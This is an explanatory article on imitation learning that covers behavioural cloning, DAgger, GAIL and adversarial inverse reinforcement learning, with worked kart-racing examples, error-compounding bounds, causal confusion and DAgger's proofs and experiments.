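# Learning from demonstrations with DAgger, GAIL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

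## What it means to learn from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations means training an AI system, called the learner, on examples of a task done well. It is used when nobody can write down a formula that scores the result. The examples come from a demonstrator, which may be a person, a planning program or another trained model. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats "imitation learning" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for the same framework. The practice is decades old. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) cites ALVINN, a driving system from 1988 whose training objective was to mimic a human driver.

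Three later methods are the usual reference points. In DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, the demonstrator corrects the learner's attempts. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the learner until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also trains the learner against a classifier, but does so to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. All three methods use the same formal model of acting step by step.

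### A kart on a track

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a program to steer a kart in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. The course floats in space, so a kart that drifts too far falls off, and the game puts it back in the middle of the track. The kart moves at a fixed speed and the program controls only the steering. A human driver supplied the demonstrations, which paired each image on the screen with a joystick position from −1 to 1.

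Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process. In this model, the *state* s is the situation at one step. For the kart, it is the screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 1,425 numbers. Strictly, a state contains everything about the present that affects what happens next. The shrunken image does not, which matters when the demonstrator can see more than the learner. The *action* a is the steering value, which the program updates five times a second. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The game engine implements them, but the learner has no formula for them and can learn about them only by driving.

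The *reward* r is a number that measures how good a state or action is. For the kart, it could be −1 for each fall and 0 otherwise, which fits how Ross and colleagues graded their drivers, by falls per lap. Many theorems use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The *horizon* T is the number of steps in one run. A lap gave about 1,000 data points, a little over three minutes of driving. The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a fall twenty seconds (100 steps) from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a fall now. Some analyses fix T and omit the discount, while others keep the discount and let the run continue forever.

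In learning from demonstrations, the learner is given a set of trajectories from the demonstrator instead of a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write "MDP\R" for a decision process without its reward, and this notation is still in use.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, written s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. A *policy* π is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability π(a | s) for each action. The kart program of Ross and colleagues uses a simple policy. It multiplies each of the 1,425 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and steers by the total.

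Ross and colleagues measure a policy by its total cost, which is T times its average cost per step, averaged over the states that the policy itself brings about. The policy therefore affects the total through both what it does in each state and which states it reaches. A learner that steers a little worse than the driver it imitates will soon reach stretches of track that the driver never saw, and small errors can compound from there.

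The *occupancy measure* puts both effects into one object. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s | π),

which is how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. The total expected reward is then a weighted sum, Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a), over all pairs.

For example, suppose a kart on a toy track is always either in the centre or at the edge, and starts in the centre. From the centre, a bump throws it to the edge one time in ten, whatever the driver does. From the edge, steering inward returns it to the centre, and steering straight leaves it at the edge. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for any driver. A driver who always steers inward at the edge has 9.17 discounted visits to the centre and 0.83 to the edge. A driver who steers inward only half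 the time has 8.59 to the centre and 1.41 to the edge, with the 1.41 split evenly between the two actions. If the reward per step is 1 in the centre and 0 at the edge, the drivers' expected discounted returns are 9.17 and 8.59.

We can also work out the second driver's rule from the even split at the edge. More generally, Ho and Ermon build on an earlier theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which we can recover by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for that state. Because total reward depends on the policy only through ρ, a learner with the driver's occupancy measure earns the same total as the driver under every possible reward function, including the one nobody wrote down. It can therefore make sense to imitate someone without knowing what they are trying to achieve.

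### A policy or a reward

A set of demonstrations can be used to learn either a policy or a reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between "how" and "why", since a policy reproduces the way the demonstrator does the task, while a reward explains the behaviour by what it achieves. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, learning a policy from a given reward by trial and error.

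A policy is ready for use. The kart program takes in a picture and outputs a steering value, with no further training or planning. A reward can't steer the kart until somebody runs reinforcement learning or a planner on it, which can take a lot of computation, but it can be reused when the kart changes. Suppose the game's designers change the kart so that the same joystick position turns it half as far. The old policy now understeers on every bend, but a reward of −1 per fall still applies, and the learner can train on it again with the new kart. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call a policy less portable than a reward. Abbeel and Ng had already appealed to the idea that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which they saw as a founding assumption of reinforcement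 learning.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred the road preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each trip had its own destination and so was strictly a separate decision process, but they used a single set of weights on features such as road type and turns for all of them. A person can also read a reward of this kind. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, make that part of their case for inferring rewards for language models. They argue that training a model to reproduce expert answers recovers no explicit objective that anyone could inspect or optimise further.

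Ho and Ermon question whether it is worth learning a cost function first when the goal is a policy. They point out that a learned cost explains the demonstrator's behaviour but does not specify what action to take, and that researchers often evaluate inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms by the policies they produce. Many of these algorithms also need a lot of computation, because they run a full round of reinforcement learning inside every update of the cost.

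The other difficulty is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. As Ziebart and colleagues note, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a learner using their algorithm will do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but they warn that the algorithm may not find the demonstrator's reward. A learned reward therefore may not transfer to the new kart. Some rewards that fit the driving depend on the old kart's handling, and those will fail on the new kart much as the policy does. The argument for learning a reward looks weak if the kart and track will never change, and it gets stronger the more the learner's conditions differ from the demonstrator's.

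### Why alignment researchers cite this work

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Demonstrations matter to the field because people can often do a task without being able to specify a reward for it. Abbeel and Ng list what a motorist weighs up: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They write that they can drive but do not believe they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well". The difficulty is deciding how much weight each consideration should get. What a driver wants is easy to say in English (they suggest "personal happiness") but hard to write as a function of the car's situation. In practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

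Hand-written rewards fail in ways their designers did not foresee. With a reward of −1 per fall, a kart at fixed speed can get a perfect score by circling forever on the widest part of the track, without finishing a lap. A single recorded lap by a human driver is evidence against that solution, even though the driver never thought of it and no one wrote a rule about it. Demonstrations carry information about goals that the demonstrator could not have listed.

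*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this to what Nate Soares called the value learning problem, and presents IRL as a possible solution to the difficulties of designing rewards by hand. However, according to the paper, the rewards that such methods learn are generally not explicitly tied to particular human values.

Language models fit this setting well. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown. Writing a formula for helpfulness and harmlessness is about as hard as writing one for good driving, and collecting examples of good answers is much easier.

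*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning treats descriptive facts about what people do as norms for what an AI should do. It adds that if human values are incommensurable, there is no single "true" utility function to find. It also warns that a reward inferred in today's environment may stop applying once the AI has changed that environment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even work that models human error usually assumes the person's policy stays fixed, whereas people learn as they go.

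The objection about facts and norms is weaker when somebody has picked the demonstrator for doing the task well. Choosing a good driver already involves a judgement about how people ought to drive, and the learner inherits that judgement. The objection is much stronger when the data are whatever people happen to do, and no choice of algorithm removes it. The worry about changed environments is technical, and AIRL was designed to address part of it.

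### From 2000 to AIRL

In 1998 Stuart Russell raised the question of how to infer rewards from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formulated the problem mathematically, described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to train a learner to match the demonstrator's discounted totals on chosen features, such as collisions or time in the middle lane. Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy in 2008 to choose among the many behaviours that match equally well. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, came from a separate line of work that treated imitation as supervised learning and tried to fix the weaknesses of that approach. In 2016 Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from maximum entropy IRL, borrowing the training scheme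 of generative adversarial networks. Fu and colleagues posted AIRL in 2017 and published it in 2018.

Of the three methods, only AIRL is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in the strict sense, though people often group all three under that name. DAgger fits a policy to the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. GAIL is easier to mistake for IRL because its derivation begins with IRL and later authors, including Wiliński and colleagues, cite it as a foundation of adversarial IRL. But Ho and Ermon present their framework as a way to bypass the IRL step and get a policy directly, and Fu and colleagues say outright that GAIL is not an IRL algorithm that seeks to recover rewards.

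### Three practical questions

For someone with a task and some demonstrations, the choice of method turns mostly on three things.

DAgger only works if the learner can go back to the demonstrator. The human driver has to supply the correct steering, lap after lap, for images that came up while the learner was driving. Ho and Ermon instead assume that the learner gets a fixed set of trajectories and may not ask for more, which is also the situation of anyone who has only recordings.

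DAgger, GAIL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning all need the learner to practise in the environment, because its own behaviour produces part of the training data. A fall during practice is harmless in a racing game, but a mistake on a real road might do serious harm. Without practice, the simplest option is behavioural cloning, the supervised copying of recorded actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) introduces DAgger as the interactive extension of behavioural cloning. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a learner confined to recorded data cannot explore what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently.

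The goal can be a policy or a reward. If the kart and the track will stay the same, a policy is enough, and DAgger or GAIL can provide one. If the kart will change, or if someone needs to know what the driver was aiming at, the learner has to recover a reward that does not depend on the old kart.

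## Copying the demonstrator by supervised learning

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It needs only recordings, with no reward, practice in the environment or further help from the demonstrator. These simple requirements, and the fact that it runs on standard supervised learning software, make it the baseline to run first. If the cloned policy does the task well, there is little reason to try a more elaborate method. If it fails, the way it fails is a clue to what to try next.

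### The procedure

Start by recording the demonstrator and cutting each trajectory into pairs of a state and the action that followed, as in the kart recordings.

The next step is to choose a loss, which measures how far a predicted action is from the recorded one. If the actions come from a short list, such as left, straight and right, the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. People usually train with the log loss, −log π(a | s), because an optimiser can reduce it gradually. Training a language model to reproduce example answers token by token is cloning with this loss. Squared error suits a continuous action such as a steering value.

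The test set should consist of whole trajectories set aside before training. Neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical, so a learner that has memorised one frame will get the next one right without having to generalise.

Then fit the policy. Ross and colleagues write the objective as

π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*),

where π* is the demonstrator's policy, Π is the set of policies that the learner can represent, ℓ is the loss and d(π*) is the distribution of states that the demonstrator visits. The error on held-out demonstrations estimates the same average with fresh data. Both numbers therefore describe how well the learner predicts *in the demonstrator's states*, and neither covers the states that the learner will reach by itself.

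The last step is to run the policy many times and count how often it completes the task. The runs should include starting positions and layouts absent from the demonstrations. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) point out that common benchmarks such as Atari games test a learner under the conditions it trained in. They offer a maze benchmark that keeps the training and test mazes separate.

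### How mistakes add up

Covariate shift is the difference between the states seen in training and the states the learner reaches when it acts. It lets the kart's small steering errors compound.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Let ε be the chance that the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the T steps of the demonstrator's runs. Then

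J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

This follows from comparing a demonstrator and a learner that start in the same state and face the same random outcomes. As long as they choose the same actions, they visit the same states and incur the same costs. The learner's first departure must therefore happen in a state that the demonstrator also visits, which is where ε applies. The chance of a departure during the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, or Tε. We don't know what the learner will do after a departure, so we assume the worst case, a cost of 1 at every step. A departure therefore adds at most T to the total cost, and the expected extra cost is at most T times Tε, or T²ε.

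The bound is tight. In an example by Ross and Bagnell, the learner goes wrong at the first step with probability Tε, in which case it incurs a cost of 1 at every step, so its total cost is (1 − Tε)J(π*) + T²ε. Its average error on the demonstrator's states is still only ε, because in those states it matches the demonstrator perfectly from the second step on, though it never reaches them after a wrong first step. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a problem with three states is enough to show that the bound is tight.

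With T = 100, which is twenty seconds of kart driving, and ε = 0.01, the clone agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time, but the bound allows 100 extra bad steps, which is all of them. The actual number depends on how long the effects of a mistake last. If the learner has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and the first mistake ruins that step and every later one, the run is ruined by step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up for t = 1 to 100 gives about 37 expected bad steps. If each mistake affects only the step where it happens, the expected number is 1.

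Ross and colleagues also cite an intermediate case that Kääriäinen published in 2006. Its formula corresponds to a sequence with two possible outputs, where a mistake makes the later outputs wrong until another mistake makes them correct again.

| Effect of a mistake | Expected bad steps, T = 100 | Expected bad steps, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs one step | 1 | 2 |
| Makes later steps wrong until the next mistake | 29 | 76 |
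| Ruins every later step | 37 | 114 |

Doubling the length of the run doubles the damage in the first row and triples it in the last row. The increase for the kart is somewhere in between, because the game resets the kart after a fall.

Longer recordings do not solve the problem. Foster and colleagues explain that the steps within a trajectory depend on one another, so in the standard analysis the error falls with the number of trajectories, not their length. The number of demonstrations needed for a fixed level of performance therefore grows with T². However, Foster and colleagues also proved that cloning with the log loss can match interactive learning under some conditions.

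Under covariate shift, the learner's runs typically begin well and then deteriorate. To check for it directly, one can ask the demonstrator what they would have done in a sample of states from those runs. If the learner's error on these states is much higher than its error on held-out demonstrations, covariate shift is present.

### Relying on a by-product of the action

A clone can also fail because it learned the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road, though, the network brakes only if the light is on, which happens only if it brakes. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out, has to use pedestrians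 as its cue instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

Such shortcuts are common because actions tend to persist from one moment to the next. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so any input that records the last action also predicts the next one. The same correlation holds in held-out demonstrations, so testing on them does not reveal the shortcut. The correlation breaks only when the learner takes over and its own past actions start to determine what it sees.

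De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks (driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a simulated one-legged robot hop) and three Atari games. One learner saw the state and the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. The other did not see the previous action. Both used the same network design and the same demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-out data. With more demonstrations, the learner that did not see the previous action approached the demonstrator's score. The learner that saw it needed many more demonstrations to get there, or never did. In Pong, it had the lower held-out loss but still played worse.

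They also reproduce Wang and colleagues' driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's recent path to the input improved held-out perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the average distance driven fell from 269 to 145, and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, with a wide spread between runs. The pattern to look for is an extra input that improves held-out error but makes the driving worse. Retraining without the suspect input and comparing actual runs tests for it.

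Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of the state variables hidden, and then search for which subset to hide. The search can compare total rewards from trial runs, or it can query the demonstrator about states where the different versions of the policy disagree most. On the hill and hopping tasks, the search by trial runs identified the right variables within tens of attempts. On the hopping task, GAIL needed about 1,500 runs to do as well, and DAgger needed tens of thousands of queries to match the search by queries. In the Atari games only the search by reward worked, which is a problem when demonstrations are used because nobody can write down a reward, though a person might still be able to score whole runs. The remedy also needs state variables that separate causes from by-products, which a raw image does not provide.

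Other remedies have fewer requirements. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state to find out which variables to hide, and needs no reward or queries. It was tested on only two simple control systems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the specific case of a policy that repeats its previous action, and its method needs no practice in the environment.

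*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases of this problem, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robot models that ignore their instructions. It notes that each case has so far needed its own fix or expensive queries to the demonstrator. It also records a dispute over whether these failures are causal confusion or just covariate shift caused by feedback. Either way, more demonstrations of the same kind will mostly contain the same misleading correlation, whereas the demonstrator's answers in the learner's own states can break it.

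### Small errors in continuous actions

The T²ε bound depends on how often the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, and with continuous actions the two almost always differ. If the driver chose 0.30 and the clone chooses 0.31, the 0-1 loss is 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n from n examples and still have an expected 0-1 loss of 1, in which case the bound gives no useful guarantee. We therefore have to measure the size of the errors and check whether small errors stay small.

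Small imitation errors can compound exponentially even in a stable system. In such a system, the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially: after t steps, a disturbance of size δ has an effect of at most Cρᵗδ, with ρ below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the system is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it, and that the demonstrator and the dynamics are smooth and free of noise. They construct tasks where a learner with n demonstrations can reduce its error on the demonstrator's states to a small εₙ, but over T steps the learned policy's cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at least a constant times 1.05ᵀεₙ, up to a cap. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 131 for T = 100 and about 17,000 for T = 200.

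The theorem applies when the learner does not know the dynamics and cannot practise. The learner's policy must also be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions must have the same distribution in every state. The result then holds for every training algorithm, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice. If the system may be unstable when left alone, the factor becomes 2ᵀ for every type of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions.

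A simplified version of their argument fits on one line. Let x be the learner's deviation from the demonstrator's path, and let it evolve as

xₜ₊₁ = ξ · 1.1 · xₜ + uₜ,

where u is the learner's correction and ξ is either +1 or −1. The demonstrations do not reveal which, because the demonstrator never leaves the path. A smooth policy behaves near the path like u = kx, so the deviation is multiplied at each step by 1.1 + k in one world and by −1.1 + k in the other. Choosing k = −1.1 removes the deviation at once in the first world and multiplies its size by 2.2 in the second. No choice of k gets the growth below 1.1 in both, and at that rate an error of 0.001 becomes 0.12 after 50 steps. In the full construction, which has more dimensions, doing nothing would be safe in either world, but a learner that does nothing fails to imitate the demonstrator.

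When Simchowitz and colleagues trained clones on the full construction, validation loss fell during training, but the clones performed worse when run. Random actions eventually did better than the learned policies because the errors from random actions did not accumulate. This is a worst case, and it does not show how many real tasks behave this way. The warning sign is a deviation that grows by a roughly constant factor per step despite a tiny held-out error.

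Each remedy breaks one of the theorem's conditions. In the simplified example, a policy that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = +1.1x brings the deviation to zero within two steps in either world. A more practical option is action chunking, where the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot executes them all before observing the state again. During a chunk, the learner's reactions cannot amplify an error, and in a stable system the error dies away. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that with long enough chunks, the error of a run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrator's states, whatever the horizon. The chunks can be fairly short, but the guarantee is lost if the robot replans after every action instead of executing the whole chunk. In a simulated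 tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

Chunking relies on the system being stable when left alone, which robot arms often achieve with a low-level controller that tracks a target position. For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrator's states are sufficiently spread out, and Zhang and colleagues get a similar effect by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the machine executes them. They record the action the demonstrator intended, so the data include examples of recovery, and they keep some noise-free runs because noise shifts the average path. On a simulated running robot, this did about as well as methods that return to the demonstrator repeatedly. However, it can't be applied to existing recordings, and disturbing the controls of a real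 car could be dangerous.

### Held-out error and real success

All three failures can occur even when held-out error is very low. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a cheap robot arm picking up a ball, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success across 930 real runs. Within each kind of policy, lower error was associated with more success, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did.

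The policy type with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs the arm never moved. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain that failure, since the demonstrator always moved. But the recordings began with the arm idle, and a policy can learn that an arm at rest stays at rest, much like the stopped car. When Cowling cut the idle time from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. Dim lighting explains part of the original failure, and the experiment covered only one task on one robot. He also measured the errors of different policies over different numbers of steps, which distorts the ranking. But two of the policies shared the same measure, and at 200 demonstrations they had nearly equal errors but success rates of 38% and 73%. Almost all of that gap came from runs in which the arm never moved.

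Other experiments also found that the policy with the lowest validation loss is not always the most successful. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the best policy on one task succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robots playing chess, found that with 100 demonstrations the validation loss was lowest early in training, when the policy never succeeded. Further training more than doubled the loss but raised the success rate to 10%.

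A better offline score may be possible. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) counts errors only in the critical parts of a task, and across 27 simulated policies its score had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success (−1 would be perfect). But the score cannot detect that an arm never starts if no demonstration shows that failure. Cowling found held-out action error useful for deciding when to stop training and for catching broken training runs. He recommends using real runs to choose between policies, and counting separately the runs in which the robot never started.

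## Asking the demonstrator for corrections: DAgger

A clone makes mistakes in states that the demonstrations didn't cover, so DAgger asks the demonstrator what to do in those states. The learner acts, the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken in each state it reaches, and the learner retrains on these answers together with all the earlier data. Ross and colleagues proved that this can limit the performance gap between learner and demonstrator to linear growth in the length of the run, whereas the T²ε bound for cloning grows with the square of the length.

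### The algorithm line by line

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step, the demonstrator controls the machine with probability βᵢ and the learner with probability 1 − βᵢ.
3. Run πᵢ for T steps, once or several times, and record the states it visits.
4. Ask the demonstrator for the action π*(s) in every recorded state s.
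5. Add the new pairs of state and action to D, keeping all the old ones.
6. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by supervised learning.
7. Go back to step 2. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The answers in step 4 are used only as labels. For the kart, the driver gives a joystick position for each image, but the kart follows the learner's steering. If the kart is heading for the edge of the track, the driver's answer shows how to get back, and recordings of good laps rarely contain examples of this.

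Usually β₁ = 1 because no trained policy exists yet, so the first round is plain cloning. The simplest schedule sets β to 0 from the second round on, so the learner chooses every action from then on. Ross and colleagues report that this often works best in practice. The alternative is to fade the demonstrator out gradually, for example with βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1. This helps because the first few policies make many mistakes and, without the demonstrator's help, can fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

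Even rare help from the demonstrator changes which states come up, and the final policy has to act without that help. With βᵢ = 0.5ⁱ⁻¹ and T = 100, the demonstrator acts at least once in 99.8% of runs in round 5, 54% in round 8 and 18% in round 10. The guarantee therefore requires the average of β over all rounds to go to zero.

Keeping the old data in step 5 makes training more stable. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues also ran SEARN, an earlier method that blends each new policy into the previous ones. Its results were unstable when each new policy completely replaced the old one.

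### From no regret to a bound on total cost

The proof first turns a policy's error rate into a total cost, then shows that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate.

Suppose the learner's policy π differs from the demonstrator's with probability ε, averaged over the states that π *itself* reaches. Imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator acts for the rest. At t = 0 the demonstrator does everything, at an expected cost of J(π*), and at t = T the learner does everything, at a cost of J(π). Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step. The learner drives before that step in either case, and the demonstrator drives after it in either case. The cost therefore rises only if the two choose different actions at that step, and then by at most u. This number, the recoverability, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator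 takes over afterwards. Adding up the T steps gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The bound for cloning uses an ε measured on the demonstrator's states, so it has to allow for the worst case at every step after the learner first departs from them. In DAgger's bound, ε also covers the states that follow a mistake.

It is harder to find a policy with a small ε on its own states, because retraining the policy changes the states. Ross and colleagues get around this with a result from online learning. In that setting, a learner commits to a policy πᵢ in each round and only then finds out the loss function ℓᵢ for that round. The loss functions may change from round to round in any way, even adversarially. The learner's average *regret* after N rounds compares its losses with those of the best single policy in hindsight:

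(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π in Π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

A *no-regret* algorithm keeps this below some number γ_N that goes to zero as N grows.

Let ℓᵢ(π) be the error of π on the states the learner reached in round i. Then ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the error of πᵢ on its own states, which is the quantity in the first part of the proof. Let ε_N be the error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. No regret means the average of the ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is at most ε_N + γ_N. Some policy in the sequence does at least as well as the average, so its error on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.

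DAgger's habit of retraining on everything so far is a standard no-regret algorithm, called Follow-The-Leader, and with a suitable loss its γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N. After a number of rounds of order uT (ignoring logarithms), the term uTγ_N is therefore no more than a constant, and some policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

To find that policy, step 7 has to test each candidate in the states it reaches when it runs alone. If that is too much work, picking one of the N policies at random for each run gives the same guarantee on average.

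### What the guarantee needs

Follow-The-Leader has low regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. Such a loss has a single minimum, and each new batch moves that minimum less as the dataset grows. Without strong convexity, Follow-The-Leader could alternate between two policies that each do badly in the states they produce. The kart program's loss is strongly convex because it is the squared error of a linear controller plus a penalty on large weights. A deep network does not meet this condition because its loss is not convex in its weights. The proof also works with any other no-regret learner.

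The bound is useful only if ε_N is small, which requires a single policy to fit the demonstrator's answers across all N rounds, including both good laps and near-falls. If the learner is too simple for that, or lacks information that the demonstrator uses, more rounds will not reduce ε_N.

How easily the demonstrator can recover from a mistake depends on the task. Suppose T is again 100 and the error rate is 0.01, this time on the learner's own states. If u = 1, as when a wrong action wastes one step and the demonstrator can recover immediately, the bound allows one extra unit of cost plus the constant. If u = T = 100, as on a cliff edge where one wrong step ends the run, it allows 100 units, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. The kart game is close to the first case, because a driver who takes the joystick back a fifth of a second after one wrong steering value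 will usually keep the kart on the track, and if the kart does fall, the game puts it back in the middle.

The theorem overestimates how many rounds DAgger needs in practice. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 10,000 for u = 1 and T = 100. In the kart experiment, 15 rounds were enough, even though laps were about 1,000 steps long.

### The 2011 experiments

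For the kart, Ross and colleagues collected one lap of data per round for 20 rounds, with the learner in full control from the second round. They compared DAgger with cloning on the same amount of data and with SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell. SMILe also asks the demonstrator for corrections, but its final controller is a random mixture of all the policies it has trained, so it sometimes picks a bad one. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the driver's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell about twice per lap. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

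In Super Mario Bros., the learner had to get Mario as far as possible through randomly generated stages in 60 seconds. The demonstrator was a near-optimal planner that could simulate the consequences of every action, so it had information that the learner lacked. The learner used about 27,000 yes-or-no features of the screen and its recent history to choose which of four buttons to press.

The clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when Mario was already pressed against a wall. DAgger's policy got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states, and the policy learned to get free. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's policy covered 3,030 units on average when β halved each round, and 2,980 when β was 0 after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the small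 difference arose because an unaided early policy collected a lot of data from the same spot, while occasional help from the planner moved Mario to new places. When β fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower.

The last test was handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words. The program reads a word from left to right and uses its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next, so an early mistake can cause a later one. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, and always using the correct one in training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger trained with the program's own guesses as that input and reached 85.5%. Nobody had to supply corrections, because the dataset already contained every correct letter. The gain was smaller than in the games, and SEARN did about as well, probably because the learner's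 earlier choices affect only a small part of its input.

All three experiments used linear learners, and they do not show whether DAgger helped because it trained on states the learner itself reached or because its data were more varied. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) tests these explanations separately. It compares two controllers for a simulated plasma, with the same network design and 1,200 training trajectories each. One learned from demonstrations in which random noise was added to the controls but not to the labels, and the other learned from one round of DAgger. The median energy left at the end was 0.624 with noise and 0.034 with DAgger. A second round of DAgger did not improve the result further.

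### The case that cloning is enough

For years, the standard argument for querying was that cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with T², while DAgger's grows with T if u is small. Foster and colleagues showed that this comparison is unfair to cloning. Let n be the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| the number of policies that the learner can choose from, and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, cloning with the log loss falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most

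8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

If each step earns at most 1, then R is at most T, so the shortfall is at most linear in the horizon. The corresponding bound for DAgger is proportional to uT · log|Π| / n, which is better only if u is well below 1.

The proof uses the chance that the learner and the demonstrator disagree at least once in a run. If the demonstrator is deterministic, this chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. The shortfall is at most R times this chance. The log loss controls this chance directly, since the sum of −log π(a | s) over a run is minus the log of the probability that the policy takes all of the demonstrator's actions. Minimising the sum over all the demonstrated runs therefore finds the policy that makes those whole runs most likely.

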